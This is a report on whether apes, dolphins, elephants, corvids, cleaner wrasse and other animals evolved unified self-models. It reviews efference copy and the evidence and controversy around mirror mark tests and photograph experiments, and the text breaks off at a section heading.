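# Did intelligent animals evolve unified self-models? Evidence from apes, corvids, cetaceans, octopuses and others

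## What a unified self-model is, and how animals can be evidence about it

A self-model is information that an agent holds about its own body, actions or states and uses to guide what it does. Bumblebees, for example, vary a lot in size, and large bees avoid narrow gaps that small bees fly through, as Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) recount in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*. A unified self-model combines what an animal registers about its body, actions, memories and knowledge, and makes all of this available together for controlling behaviour.

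Great apes, elephants, dolphins, crows and octopuses can all solve new problems flexibly, and biologists think that several of these lineages became intelligent independently. Did these animals each also evolve an integrated representation of themselves, or only separate, unconnected abilities, such as recognising a reflection or sensing that they caused an event?

Writers can easily confuse three claims: that an animal has a self-related ability, that it has several, and that these abilities share one representation. Only the last is a claim about unity. Imagine a crow that has lost two flight feathers. If it uses one representation of its body for all its behaviour, the loss should immediately affect which gaps it flies through, which branches it tries to reach and how long it hesitates before a hard landing. If each skill depends on a separate representation, the crow has several self-related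 abilities but no unified self-model, and it may soon give up on the far branch yet still clip its wing when it flies through the gap.

An animal needs very little to have *some* self-model. *Trichoplax*, a disc-shaped sea animal about a millimetre across, has no nervous system or true muscles. Cells around its rim each contain a tiny crystal that shifts when the animal tilts, and individuals without these cells cannot move against gravity on a slope. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) discusses this case and proposes the idea of a *body-self*, an organisation of movement, sensing and body shape that lets an organism act as a single unit. A body-self needs no complex thought, and a brain, where there is one, is only part of it. This is a real kind of unity, but it lies in how the body works, and an animal can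 have it without holding any combined information about itself.

Some researchers distrust all talk of representation. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, point out that nobody observes an animal's internal representations directly. Experimenters see behaviour that is consistent with a representation, but there is usually another possible explanation. Defining a self-model by its use partly answers this objection, because experimenters can look for the consequences of shared information whatever form that information takes in the nervous system.

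### Efference copy: the minimal line between self and world

When the eyes jump to the right, the whole scene slides to the left across the visual field. It would slide in the same way if the eyes had stayed still and the scene had moved. The receptors respond to the slide, whatever its cause. Biologists call sensory input that an animal brings about by its own actions *reafference*, and input from outside events *exafference*. The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that animals separate the two with an *efference copy*, an internal copy of a motor command, which the nervous system uses to predict the sensations that the movement will cause. For an eye movement, a simplified version runs like this:

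1. Motor areas send the eye muscles a command to turn 10 degrees to the right.
2. A copy of the command travels to areas that process vision.
3. There it yields a prediction: the scene will slide 10 degrees to the left.
4. The eyes turn, and the actual slide registers on the retina.
5. The nervous system compares the two. Where they match, it damps the response and treats the slide as self-caused. Any remainder passes on as news of the outside world.

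If *s* is the slide that the eyes register and *p* is the predicted slide, then *s* − *p* estimates how much of the slide came from movement in the world. Suppose the trees slide 10 degrees to the left, as predicted, and a bird in front of them slides 12. Subtracting the prediction leaves 0 degrees for the trees and 2 degrees for the bird's own movement.

*A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes the same sequence for speech, where researchers have measured the damping. The auditory cortex responds less to a person's own voice during speech than to a recording of it played back later. The damping disappears when experimenters distort the voice in real time, so the prediction must include details of how the voice should sound. *Corollary discharge* is the broader term for such signals, which can start at several levels of the motor system and need not be literal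 copies of a command.

Simply subtracting the command would often give the wrong answer. A fish that stops beating its tail keeps gliding, so water keeps flowing over the flow sensors along its flanks. Jékely and colleagues explain that the suppressing signal can outlast the command and continue through the glide. The prediction therefore has to account for the body's inertia and the properties of the water. In some animals, it can also change with experience. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, mormyrids, a family of weakly electric fish, use an adjustable "negative image" to cancel the expected effects of their own behaviour and so stay sensitive to signals from outside.

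All this is useful to an animal. Chittka and colleagues give the example of a fist that suddenly appears in front of someone's face. The fist is harmless if the person has just raised their own hand to inspect the knuckles, but it may be an attack if they sent no command to move their hand.

Distinguishing self-caused sensations from external ones does not require a concept of oneself. In the cricket, a single neuron does this by quieting the auditory neurons while the animal chirps. Larvae of the marine worm *Platynereis* manage part of the task without a copy of the motor command. Some of their flow sensors sit at the one point on the head where the current from their own swimming drops to zero, which probably lets those cells detect currents from elsewhere. Each mechanism only separates the effects of a particular movement from other sensations, and only for a moment. Neither represents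 a lasting individual with a particular body size, past and gaps in its knowledge.

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, describe three grades of self-consciousness. The lowest is distinguishing self from other. The second is awareness of one's own body as a persisting object in the world, which an animal plausibly needs to pass the mirror mark test, where it must use a mirror to find a mark on its own body. At the highest grade, an animal is aware that it has experiences, that they continue over time and that other individuals have experiences of their own. Birch and colleagues find very little evidence of this grade outside humans. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, similarly distinguish a mental representation of oneself from an "ecological self", which rests on feedback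 from movement and which they would grant even to nematode worms.

Efference copy may nonetheless contribute to a richer self-model. In people with schizophrenia, the brain damps its response to their own voice less than usual, and Whitford and Ford connect this fault to some patients' tendency to attribute sensations they produced themselves to outside agents. In humans, at least, efference copy seems to contribute to the sense of agency.

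### What consciousness and intelligence have to do with it

Much of the research on animal selves is about consciousness, meaning subjective experience, because scientists who want to know whether a bee or an octopus feels anything have reason to ask how it separates itself from the world. The two are still different subjects, since none of the five steps above requires subjective experience. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, proposes a link between efference copies and experience, but efference copies function whether or not that hypothesis is true.

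Chittka and colleagues anticipate the objection that engineers could program each of the behaviours in their review into a robot that has no experiences. They reply that evolution would be unlikely to produce creatures that merely act as if they were conscious, because that would waste resources. The objection does not affect the study of self-models. A robot that held information about its own width and used it to choose doorways would fully meet the definition of having a self-model, whether or not it felt anything.

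This report therefore uses experiments from consciousness research without adopting the conclusions about experience drawn from them. For example, if an octopus study discusses whether the animal contains one subject or several, the relevant evidence is its findings about which information reached which arm.

Birch and colleagues reject a single scale from less to more conscious and describe species along five dimensions, two of which are unity (integration at a given moment) and selfhood. An animal can have one without much of the other. It might combine sight, sound and smell into one picture of its surroundings while representing almost nothing about itself, or it might hold plenty of information about itself but never combine it. A unified self-model needs some of both, so evidence of general integration in a brain is not enough to show that the animal has one.

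Intelligence is a third concept, separate from self-related information and from a unified self-model. Barton and Barrett note that comparative psychologists use the word for a loose bundle of general capacities, including problem solving, innovation and impulse control. Behavioural flexibility is a narrower notion and easier to work with. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, call behaviour flexible when an animal can change the rules that govern it, through experience and throughout life. They also warn against building a mental mechanism into the definition of the behaviour it should explain. Similarly, defining "intelligent" to include self-awareness would assume an answer to the question of whether intelligent animals evolved self-models. *Trichoplax* has a trace of self-related information but no real intelligence. Only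 evidence can settle whether the reverse case exists, a highly flexible animal whose self-knowledge lies in unconnected pieces.

### The family tree and the logic of convergence

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, marine reptiles from the age of the dinosaurs, each evolved a dorsal fin and a tail fin after their ancestors returned to the sea. Minds may also converge. Crows and parrots often perform about as well as primates in cognitive tests, although *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* dates their last common ancestor with primates to more than 300 million years ago.

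The tree below shows how the main animals in this debate are related. The numbers are approximate dates of each split, in millions of years ago.

```
Common ancestor of all seven groups (about 570)
├─ branch with octopuses and insects (about 560)
│  ├─ octopuses
│  └─ insects
└─ branch with vertebrates (about 427)
   ├─ ray-finned fish
   └─ line leading to birds and mammals (about 320)
      ├─ birds, including corvids
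      └─ placental mammals (86 to 100)
         ├─ elephants
         └─ primates and cetaceans (somewhat later)
            ├─ primates
            └─ cetaceans
```

The dates come mostly from molecular clocks, which estimate ages from genetic differences and are calibrated with fossils. In one of the main analyses in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) estimate that the living animals with two-sided bodies began to diverge 578 to 568 million years ago. They put the split within the branch that includes both octopuses and insects at 567 to 557 million years ago, so the vertebrate line must have separated from that branch between those two events. Older studies gave earlier dates.

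Ray-finned fish, which include most living fish, separated from the line that led to land vertebrates 427 million years ago, according to *Multi-locus phylogenetic analysis reveals the pattern and tempo of bony fish evolution*. *Time in mind* dates the split between birds and mammals to about 320 million years ago. *The Interrelationships of Placental Mammals and the Limits of Phylogenetic Inference* places the oldest split among living placental mammals, which separates elephants from primates and cetaceans, between 86 and 100 million years ago. Primates and cetaceans belong to sister groups on the same side of that split, according to *Early History of Mammals Is Elucidated*, so they parted later.

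The evolutionary tree matters because related species are not independent pieces of evidence. If chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans all pass some test, they may have inherited the ability from one ancestor, in which case the three results reflect a single evolutionary event. Counting them as three successes would then count the same history several times, and *The influence of body size and net diversification rate on molecular evolution* warns that this can produce a spurious association between traits. A second species of crow therefore adds little to the case that intelligence and self-models go together, while a distantly related animal such as an octopus could add a great deal.

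Mikhalevich and colleagues describe independent origins as "natural experiments". The more distantly related the groups that share a combination of traits, the more likely it is that similar demands produced it, rather than chance or a peculiarity of one lineage. The argument also needs evidence from animals that lack the combination. If intelligence tends to bring a unified self-model, such models should be rarer among animals that behave inflexibly, and a flexible animal without one counts against the idea.

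The number of independent origins depends on what the ancestors could already do. If early vertebrates had self-awareness, as Kohda and colleagues suspect, several apparent origins are actually one. Even octopuses and vertebrates inherited some cell types and developmental mechanisms from their common ancestor, though Mikhalevich and colleagues hold that their nervous systems grew large separately and that much of the architecture also evolved separately.

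The other, more awkward complication is Barton and Barrett's argument that researchers look for human abilities in other species and then call whatever they find convergence. People describe crows as feathered apes, but nobody describes humans as "wingless crows, limbed dolphins or bony octopuses". In their view, sensing and moving are part of cognition, so very different bodies should lead to very different minds.

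This is a good reason not to expect an octopus to have anything like a human body image, but a weaker reason to give up the comparison. Two lineages could each have evolved ways to share self-related information between tasks, yet differ completely in what that information is and how their nervous systems encode it.

### Three signs of unity

A good sign that an animal's self-related abilities draw on one representation is that information from one part of the body guides another part. Birch and colleagues describe a standard design, *interocular transfer*, in which experimenters train an animal to respond to something it sees with one eye and then present the same thing to the other eye. In pigeons, training transfers between the lower frontal regions of the two visual fields, which guide pecking. It fails to transfer between the upper and lateral regions in nearly all pigeons, and nobody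 knows why it transfers in a few.

But such experiments usually concern a fact about the world, such as which coloured shape brings food. A fact that transfers can be evidence of a unified self-model only if it is about the animal itself, such as an injury, a load it is carrying or how far it can reach.

Conflicts between signals or needs are also informative if a single control process settles them. Experimenters can give the two eyes contradictory information and see whether the animal resolves it. A single coherent movement is weak evidence, because a body can only go one way at a time and two separate systems that block each other would also produce one movement. A response that varies with the strength of both sides is stronger evidence. In one experiment that Birch and colleagues cite, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber, and they tolerated lower temperatures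 for sweeter solutions. Cold and sweetness reach the brain through different senses, so some process must have weighed them against each other. That suggests common control over competing needs, although the rats need not have represented much about themselves to do it.

The remaining sign of a unified self-model is that self-related abilities are correlated across individuals. If judging one's own size and judging one's own memory depend on a common store of information, then animals that are good at one should tend to be good at the other, and damage to the store should harm both. But bold, healthy or motivated animals do better at everything, which would also produce a correlation. Kohda and colleagues note that even in great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30 to 40 percent of individuals pass the mirror mark test, and they suspect that curiosity explains much of the difference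 between those that pass and those that fail. A fair test would therefore measure whether scores on self-related tasks correlate more closely with one another than with scores on equally hard tasks that require no self-knowledge. The methods that Birch and colleagues list for studying unity include no test of this kind.

An experiment that changes the animal would provide stronger evidence than any correlation. Researchers could add a small weight to a bird, let it learn the weight's effect in one task, and then see whether it behaves differently in another task before it has practised.

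## Mirror tests in apes, dolphins, elephants and corvids

The best-known experiment on animal selves is the mirror mark test, which the American psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in *Chimpanzees: self-recognition* (1970). A full version has five steps:

1. **Exposure.** The animal spends hours or days with a mirror. At first it may threaten or court the reflection, or look behind the glass. Some animals then move on to contingency testing, meaning unusual movements that seem to check whether the image moves with them. A few go further and use the mirror to look at parts of themselves that they cannot otherwise see.
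2. **The hidden mark.** Researchers put a spot of dye, paint or paper on one of those parts, choosing a material that the animal should not be able to smell or feel.
3. **The sham mark.** They apply an invisible mark in the same way, at another time or on another part of the body. An animal that touches both marks equally is probably reacting to how they feel.
4. **The no-mirror control.** They count how often the animal touches the marked spot when it has no mirror.
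5. **The test.** They give the mirror back and count again.

An animal passes the mirror test if it examines the visible mark only when it can see its reflection, and leaves the sham mark alone. Few of the famous studies included every step, and much of the dispute over them is about the steps they left out.

### Chimpanzees, monkeys and gorillas

Gallup housed each of four young chimpanzees alone with a full-length mirror for 10 days. At first they threatened the reflection and called to it. After two or three days they were using the mirror to pick food from their teeth, make faces and groom parts of their bodies they had never seen. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. When he returned the mirror, the chimpanzees touched the marks more than 25 times as often as they had without it, and some sniffed their fingers afterwards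 (Gallup, *Self-Recognition in Primates*, 1977). He used no sham mark, but he had tried the dye on his own skin to check that he could not feel it. He also marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye, so the first group must have learned something during the 10 days.

Macaques of three species failed the mirror test after up to 21 days with a mirror. Gallup later gave one crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours of exposure over five months, and it showed no convincing sign of recognising itself.

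Gallup recalled in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* that the chimpanzee result "didn't require any statistics", but the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagreed. In *Self-recognition in primates* (1995), she objected that Gallup had published only group totals, which hid how each animal behaved. He had also always run the no-mirror period first, a few hours after the anaesthetic, so the chimpanzees might have touched their faces more in the mirror period because they were waking up. Later results were much weaker. Thirty chimpanzees tested by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's team touched their marks 2.5 times on average without the mirror and 3.9 times with it, and the animals varied widely. In another sample, only one chimpanzee in 11 touched its marks more with the mirror.

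Heyes proposed testing this by counting touches to the marked brow and ear and to the unmarked brow and ear, with and without a mirror. A chimpanzee waking from the anaesthetic should touch all four places more, whereas one that has seen the dye should favour the marked places, and only when it has the mirror. Povinelli's team made this comparison in 1997. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report in *The Mirror Test* that the chimpanzees touched the marked features almost exclusively, and only when they could see themselves. Their interest peaked as soon as the mirror appeared and then faded, whereas recovery from the anaesthetic should have produced a gradual rise. This is good evidence that some chimpanzees use a mirror to find marks on themselves.

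Many chimpanzees fail the mark test. Povinelli's team gave mirrors to 92 chimpanzees, of which 21 clearly used them to explore their own bodies and nine showed weak signs of doing so. Only about half of the 21 passed the mark test. If so many members of the best-studied species fail, one animal's failure is weak evidence about what its species can do.

Orangutans pass too, and several captive bonobos have used mirrors to explore their bodies, but most gorillas do not recognize themselves. In *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas*, Suarez and Gallup (1981) checked separately that their gorillas were interested in marks and motivated to touch them, yet the gorillas did not use the mirror to find hidden marks. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues, 2025) counts only three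 gorillas with any evidence of self-recognition. Gorillas did no better when researchers angled two mirrors so that they could not meet their own gaze, which counts against the popular explanation that they avoid eye contact and so never study the reflection. Gallup suspected that the ancestors of gorillas had the ability and that gorillas lost it. If he was right, the great apes still represent one origin of mirror self-recognition.

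### Dolphins and a beluga whale

In 2001 Diana Reiss and Lori Marino reported that two captive bottlenose dolphins had passed the mirror test. Scientific American's *Dolphin Self-Recognition Mirrors Our Own* describes how they drew on the dolphins with black ink, pretended to draw with a water-filled marker, or left them unmarked. The dolphins ignored the sham marks at first. But once they had seen real ones, they also went to the mirror after a sham marking and seemed to search for the mark, according to Science News' *Dolphins may seek selves in mirror images*. Reiss and Marino interpreted this as self-aware curiosity, and they may well have been right. But it also means that the marker's touch had become enough to send a dolphin to the mirror, which makes the sham mark a poorer control.

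Dolphins also have no hands to touch a mark with, so observers have to judge whether a twist in front of the mirror is an inspection, a greeting or play. *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins* (Morrison and Reiss, 2018) followed two young dolphins for three years and reported self-directed behaviour in both, but critics again asked how the observers had told it apart from other behaviour.

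In *Through the looking glass*, Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022) drew a ring around each eye of four dolphins. Either both rings were transparent or one was yellow. They then timed how long each dolphin turned each eye to the mirror. The three males habitually swam anticlockwise, which exposed the right eye more. When the yellow ring was on the left, they looked more with the left eye. When it was on the right, they looked somewhat more with the right eye, but the change was too small to separate from their habit. Three of the four dolphins spent longer at the mirror when they wore yellow. The fourth hardly used the mirror, but it swam up and turned its yellow-ringed eye towards the water's surface, which also reflects. At one of the two pools, the dolphins could also watch each other through a net, and they looked no longer at a companion with a yellow ring than at one with transparent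 rings. The sample is small, but this is the best evidence of mirror-guided self-inspection outside the great apes.

The evidence for beluga whales is much weaker. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 2001 of four whales, two of which showed self-directed behaviour at a mirror. One of these two, Natasha, passed one of her 13 mark tests. In that session she kept the marked side towards the mirror for 187 of the 220 seconds she spent there, compared with 8 of 23 seconds before she was marked. She never presented a sham-marked spot in this way. The other whale, her daughter, failed all 15 of her tests. Since there were 28 tests and scoring them took some judgement, the one pass could be luck.

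### One elephant, two magpies and many crows

For *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (2006), Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss set up a mirror almost 2.5 metres square for three adult females at the Bronx Zoo. Two tried to climb the wall that held the mirror, apparently to see what was behind it. All three brought food to the mirror and ate there or moved their heads rhythmically in and out of view. The researchers then painted a white X on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible X on the other.

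An elephant named Happy passed in one session. She touched her head 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, always on or near the visible X and never near the sham mark. The other two elephants touched neither mark, and Happy ignored hers on every later test. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that a dab of paint is trivial to an animal that covers itself in mud, and that animals lose interest once they know a mark is harmless. Both explanations are plausible. A more serious weakness is that they never tested an elephant with a visible mark and a covered mirror, which would have shown whether the mirror was necessary. That control mattered because they could not separate the elephants from their companions, who might have drawn attention to the paint.

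The magpie study, *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (2008), had better controls. Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün stuck a coloured or black paper mark on the throats of five birds, and the black mark barely showed against the feathers. Each bird wore each kind of mark twice in front of a mirror and twice in front of a dull plate. Two birds, Gerti and Goldie, scratched or pecked at the throat significantly more when they had a coloured mark and a mirror, and stopped after removing the mark. A third bird gave weaker evidence. The other two mostly avoided the mirror or attacked it.

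This result made magpies famous because it suggested that birds had evolved self-recognition separately from mammals. Another team later failed to replicate it using a very similar procedure and more birds. During the mark test, those magpies directed more behaviour at their own bodies in front of cardboard than in front of the mirror. The new birds came from the wild and the original five were hand-raised, which might have affected the results. Still, two successful birds from one laboratory are weak evidence after a larger group has failed.

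*A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* found no evidence of self-recognition in ravens, azure-winged magpies or carrion crows. It reports that the only corvids to have passed the mirror test are Eurasian magpies and Indian house crows, and both results have been hard to repeat. Indifference to marks does not explain all of these failures, because the birds in *Carrion crows (Corvus corone corone) fail the mirror mark test yet again* (2020) interacted with a mark when they could see it directly.

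### Monkeys that learned to pass

Rhesus macaques fail the ordinary mirror test, but *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (de Waal, 2019) describes two experiments that got them to examine themselves. In one, monkeys with surgical head implants used a mirror to groom around the implant, which they could feel as well as see. In the other, researchers held monkeys in front of a mirror, shone a painful laser spot on their faces, and used food rewards to teach them to connect the spot they saw with the place they felt. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched ordinary dye marks on their own faces, and they also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys.

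De Waal gives the trained result almost no weight, and compares it to teaching a monkey to type a line of Shakespeare. An older dispute over pigeons was also about whether success after training shows self-recognition. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues rewarded three pigeons for pecking at marks they had found with a mirror, and the birds then pecked at dots on their own chests that a bib hid from direct view. Gallup replied that coaching people on the answers to an IQ test raises their scores without making them cleverer. He added that pigeons that recognised themselves should also have used the mirror to preen, and these pigeons did not.

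Gallup's point about preening is useful because training an animal to give the response that counts as a pass removes most of the reason to believe that the response reflects understanding. Some of that reason returns if the animal then does things that nobody rewarded, such as inspecting its teeth. The implant monkeys are more interesting than the laser monkeys because nobody taught them to groom in front of a mirror. They suggest that a macaque already has information about where things are on its head, but in the ordinary test lacks a link between this information and the reflection. The Scientist's *Are monkeys self-aware?* quotes the primate researcher Christopher Coe making a similar point, that rhesus monkeys can acquire the ability in the right setting.

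### Which species have really passed?

Gallup never accepted most of the later claims. According to Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026), he and the psychologist James Anderson argued in 2020 that only humans, chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans had given "clear, consistent, and convincing evidence" of understanding what a mirror shows them about themselves. The positive results in other animals mostly came from one or two individuals, and attempts to repeat them seldom succeeded. The dolphins could not touch their marks, and they kept gazing at them for a suspiciously long time, whereas apes lose interest within minutes.

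One fair reply is that chimpanzees would not look very consistent either if researchers had tested only three of them. That is a reason to test more elephants, but it doesn't strengthen the result from Happy. Kohda and colleagues argue from their work on the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, that many animals may fail the test only because the mark means nothing to them. The objection about long gazing does not apply to the dolphins that Loth and colleagues tested, which looked for only about a second and a half at a time.

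De Waal rejects the idea that a species either has self-awareness or lacks it. When he and his colleagues showed capuchin monkeys a mirror or an unfamiliar monkey, females made about 38 times more eye contact with the reflection than with the stranger, and males about 11 times more. The difference appeared as soon as the monkeys saw the mirror. Capuchins do not pass the mark test, but they evidently do not take the reflection for an ordinary stranger, contrary to what Gallup's account of monkeys would suggest.

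Gallup and Anderson were right to doubt the elephant and the magpies, and the same caution applies to the belugas. Their position on dolphins looks too strict after the 2022 experiment. If only great apes recognise themselves in mirrors, the ability probably evolved once, but if dolphins do too, it probably evolved twice among mammals, which would be a case of convergence. The evidence for corvids, which would extend the pattern to birds, is not yet dependable.

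### A concept of oneself, or a match between movements?

Even if an animal passes the mirror test flawlessly, it is unclear what it has understood. Gallup defines self-awareness as the ability to become the object of one's own attention. He argued that an animal must already have a sense of itself to work out whose reflection it is seeing, and that this sense also lets it use its own experience to judge what others want or know. Gallup and colleagues therefore predict that species that fail the mirror test should also lack empathy, gratitude and deliberate deception.

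Evidence from monkeys counts against the prediction. Stump-tailed macaques were among the monkeys that failed the mirror test in 1970, yet Distillations reports that they console distressed companions. Consolation might not require any understanding of another animal's mind, but success on a false-belief test is harder to explain without it. Japanese macaques have passed a version of this standard test, which checks whether an individual understands that others can be mistaken.

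In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed a simpler explanation, *kinaesthetic-visual matching*. A chimpanzee feels its arm rise as it sees the arm in the mirror rise. After enough of these matches, it can use the image as a guide to its own body, so when it sees a red spot on the brow in the mirror, it reaches for its own brow. This resembles the comparison in an efference copy, with the mirror adding a visual consequence of each movement. The chimpanzee needs no stored picture of its face and no thoughts about itself. Heyes likewise argued that using a mirror to inspect one's body would not imply a self-concept. The psychologist Alain Morin holds that passing the test shows at most awareness of the body as a visible object, with little or no awareness of thoughts and feelings.

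The two accounts make different predictions about images that don't move in step with the animal. An animal that relies entirely on matching should not recognise a still photograph of itself, and it should have trouble with a delayed video. An animal that remembers what it looks like should recognise the photograph. Vanhooland and colleagues note that chimpanzees have recognised themselves in photographs, so matching cannot be the full explanation for that species. The elephant, magpie and dolphin experiments described here all used live reflections, so they cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

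Matching also doesn't easily explain some of the failures. In *Crows (Corvus corone ssp.) check contingency in a mirror* (2020), the birds made movements usually interpreted as contingency testing, or checking whether the reflection moves with them, but still failed the mark test. They may not have noticed the match, or they may have noticed it but not cared about the mark. By contrast, Loth and colleagues found that their dolphins inspected their marks without any contingency testing, possibly because they were already familiar with reflections from windows and the water surface.

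Recognising itself in a photograph would still fall well short of Gallup's self-concept, because an animal might know its own face in the same way that it knows a companion's. Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness* describes the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf's intermediate position, that an animal passes the mirror test by comparing its reflection with how it expects to look. This has an advantage over pure matching, which could let a chimpanzee locate the red spot but not recognise that the spot is new.

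### How much unity a pass requires

To touch the dye on its brow, a chimpanzee must combine what it sees in the mirror with information about where its brow is and how to move its hand there. All three explanations require this. It is a small but real part of a unified self-model, because the animal uses what it sees of its own body to guide a movement towards a place it cannot see directly.

The mark test doesn't show that an animal uses the same information in the rest of its behaviour. Gallup believed that self-related abilities are linked, and he and his colleagues point to people with damage to the frontal cortex, who can have trouble recognising their own faces, judging themselves and remembering their own past. But frontal damage disrupts many abilities at once, and this evidence comes from humans rather than other animals. When Vanhooland and colleagues gave the same chimpanzees and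 gorillas both a mirror task and a task about the animal's own body, they found no correlation between performance on the two.

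## The cleaner wrasse: self-recognition in a small-brained fish

The cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*) is a coral-reef fish that grows to about 15 centimetres long. It eats parasites and mucus off the skin of larger fish, which biologists call its clients. Since 2019 a research group in Osaka, Japan, has reported that the wrasse passes the mirror mark test, far more often than chimpanzees do. If the group is right, whatever ability the test measures does not require a large brain.

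A wrasse has no hand or trunk to touch a mark with, but like many fish, it scrapes itself against rocks and sand to remove parasites. The researchers therefore marked the throat, which a wrasse cannot see directly, and counted how often each fish scraped it.

### The first four fish

Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten wild-caught wrasses a mirror that covered one wall of the tank. Seven attacked their reflections, mostly on the first day. As the fighting died down, the same seven began to make quick, odd movements at the mirror, such as dashing along it or swimming upside down. These movements peaked at about 36 an hour. Each fish had one or two favourite movements, and wrasses that faced a real fish behind glass made none of them. The researchers thought these movements could be contingency testing.

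The researchers then injected small dots of soft plastic under the skin. Four fish were marked on the throat, first with a transparent dot as a sham mark and later with a brown one that resembled a parasite. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all, and only when they had both the brown mark and the mirror. Four other fish had marks on their heads, but the researchers excluded those results because wrasses often scrape their faces anyway.

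The fish that scraped most often, 16 times, was one of three that had shown little aggression and hardly any of the odd movements. Either a wrasse can pass the mark test without contingency testing, as the dolphins in Loth's experiment apparently did, or the odd movements were not contingency testing.

Kohda and colleagues concluded that the cleaner wrasse passes the mirror test, but that this does not make it self-aware. They think the fish treats what it sees in the mirror as part of its own body, without needing a concept of itself.

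### An itch, a signal or self-inspection?

The journal published the study alongside a commentary by de Waal, who doubted that the fish had passed. Scraping is a fixed movement that many fish make, so he wanted to see behaviour that occurs only in front of a mirror. He also suspected that the injected dot hurt or itched. A fish that felt something on its throat and saw a parasite in the mirror might connect the two, much as the macaques with head implants did. He placed the wrasse at the level of monkeys.

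Gallup told National Geographic that a wrasse might instead scrape its throat to alert "the other fish" in the mirror to a parasite on that fish. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, he said that wrasses have a hardwired preoccupation with spots that look like parasites, so the choice of mark may have distorted the test. In *Self-Recognition in Animals*, Gallup and Anderson (2020) called for tests on more animals, replication, preferably by different laboratories, and controls for simpler explanations.

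Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) responded with six experiments in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. New students repeated the original test on eight new fish, and all eight scraped at the brown mark when they had the mirror. All six fish in a second experiment did the same, bringing the total to 14 out of 14. The fish scraped the rest of their bodies about as often as before, so the mark had not simply made them restless. This result partly answers de Waal's first doubt, because even a stereotyped movement can be aimed at a particular place.

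To find out how fish react to an itchy mark, the researchers injected six other fish about 3 millimetres deep, rather than less than 1 millimetre. Those fish scraped about 2.5 times an hour without a mirror, whereas none of the 14 fish with shallow marks scraped its throat when there was no mirror. A shallow mark might still cause a sensation too faint to provoke scraping by itself.

The evidence from colour is better. Six fish wore blue, green and brown marks at different times, all of the same material and in the same place. All six scraped at the brown mark, and none scraped at the blue or green ones. The brown mark always came last, when two earlier injections might have made the throat sore, but the eight fish in the first experiment had worn only a transparent mark before the brown one. Feeling a faint sensation and seeing a spot of any colour is therefore not enough to cause scraping.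 This leaves a narrower version of de Waal's objection, that a faint sensation might be enough when combined with the sight of a spot that looks like a parasite.

There was less support for Gallup's idea that a wrasse scrapes itself to alert another fish to a parasite on that fish. If he were right, a wrasse should scrape when it sees a mark on another. The researchers marked the throats of six fish and let them see one another in pairs through glass, but none scraped in two hours.

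The group also moved the mirror to the other end of the tank. Rhesus macaques used to a mirror threaten their reflections again after such a move, but the wrasses stayed calm. Kohda and colleagues admit that a wrasse would also have stayed calm if it took its reflection for a familiar neighbour.

### What the fish did with photographs

Still photographs can test the movement-matching explanation. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) showed ten wrasses photographs before they had seen a mirror and again after they had passed the mark test. Some of the later pictures combined one fish's face with another's body. The researchers flipped each fish's own picture left to right to match its mirror image. The table gives the average number of attacks in five minutes.

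| Photograph | Before the mirror | After passing the mark test |
|---|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face, stranger's body | – | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | – | 19.0 |

Whether the wrasses attacked evidently depended on the face. But a fish might leave a picture of its own face alone because the face has become familiar, without recognising it as its own. To test this, the researchers relied on the fact that many territorial animals tolerate a known neighbour but attack it if it disappears and then returns. After a day's absence, eight wrasses attacked a picture of a neighbour's face an average of 9.1 times, a stranger's 17.5 times and their own only 1.5 times.

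That comparison may be weak evidence, because the fish had lived with a mirror for months but had known the neighbour for only a few days, so their own faces were also by far the most familiar.

The last experiment in the series is harder to explain away. Eight wrasses that were used to mirrors and had no mark on their throats each saw a photograph of itself with a brown spot on the throat. Six of them scraped their own throats. None did so when shown an unmarked picture of itself or a marked picture of a familiar fish. An itch cannot explain this if the fish had nothing under their skin. But the numbers are small. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three fish scraped only once in an hour.

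These results count against movement matching as the whole explanation, since a photograph does not move, but it could still play a role in learning. The fish stopped attacking pictures of themselves only after they had spent time with a mirror. Kohda and colleagues suggest that a wrasse first identifies its reflection by matching movements and then remembers the face.

### From a remembered face to "private self-awareness"

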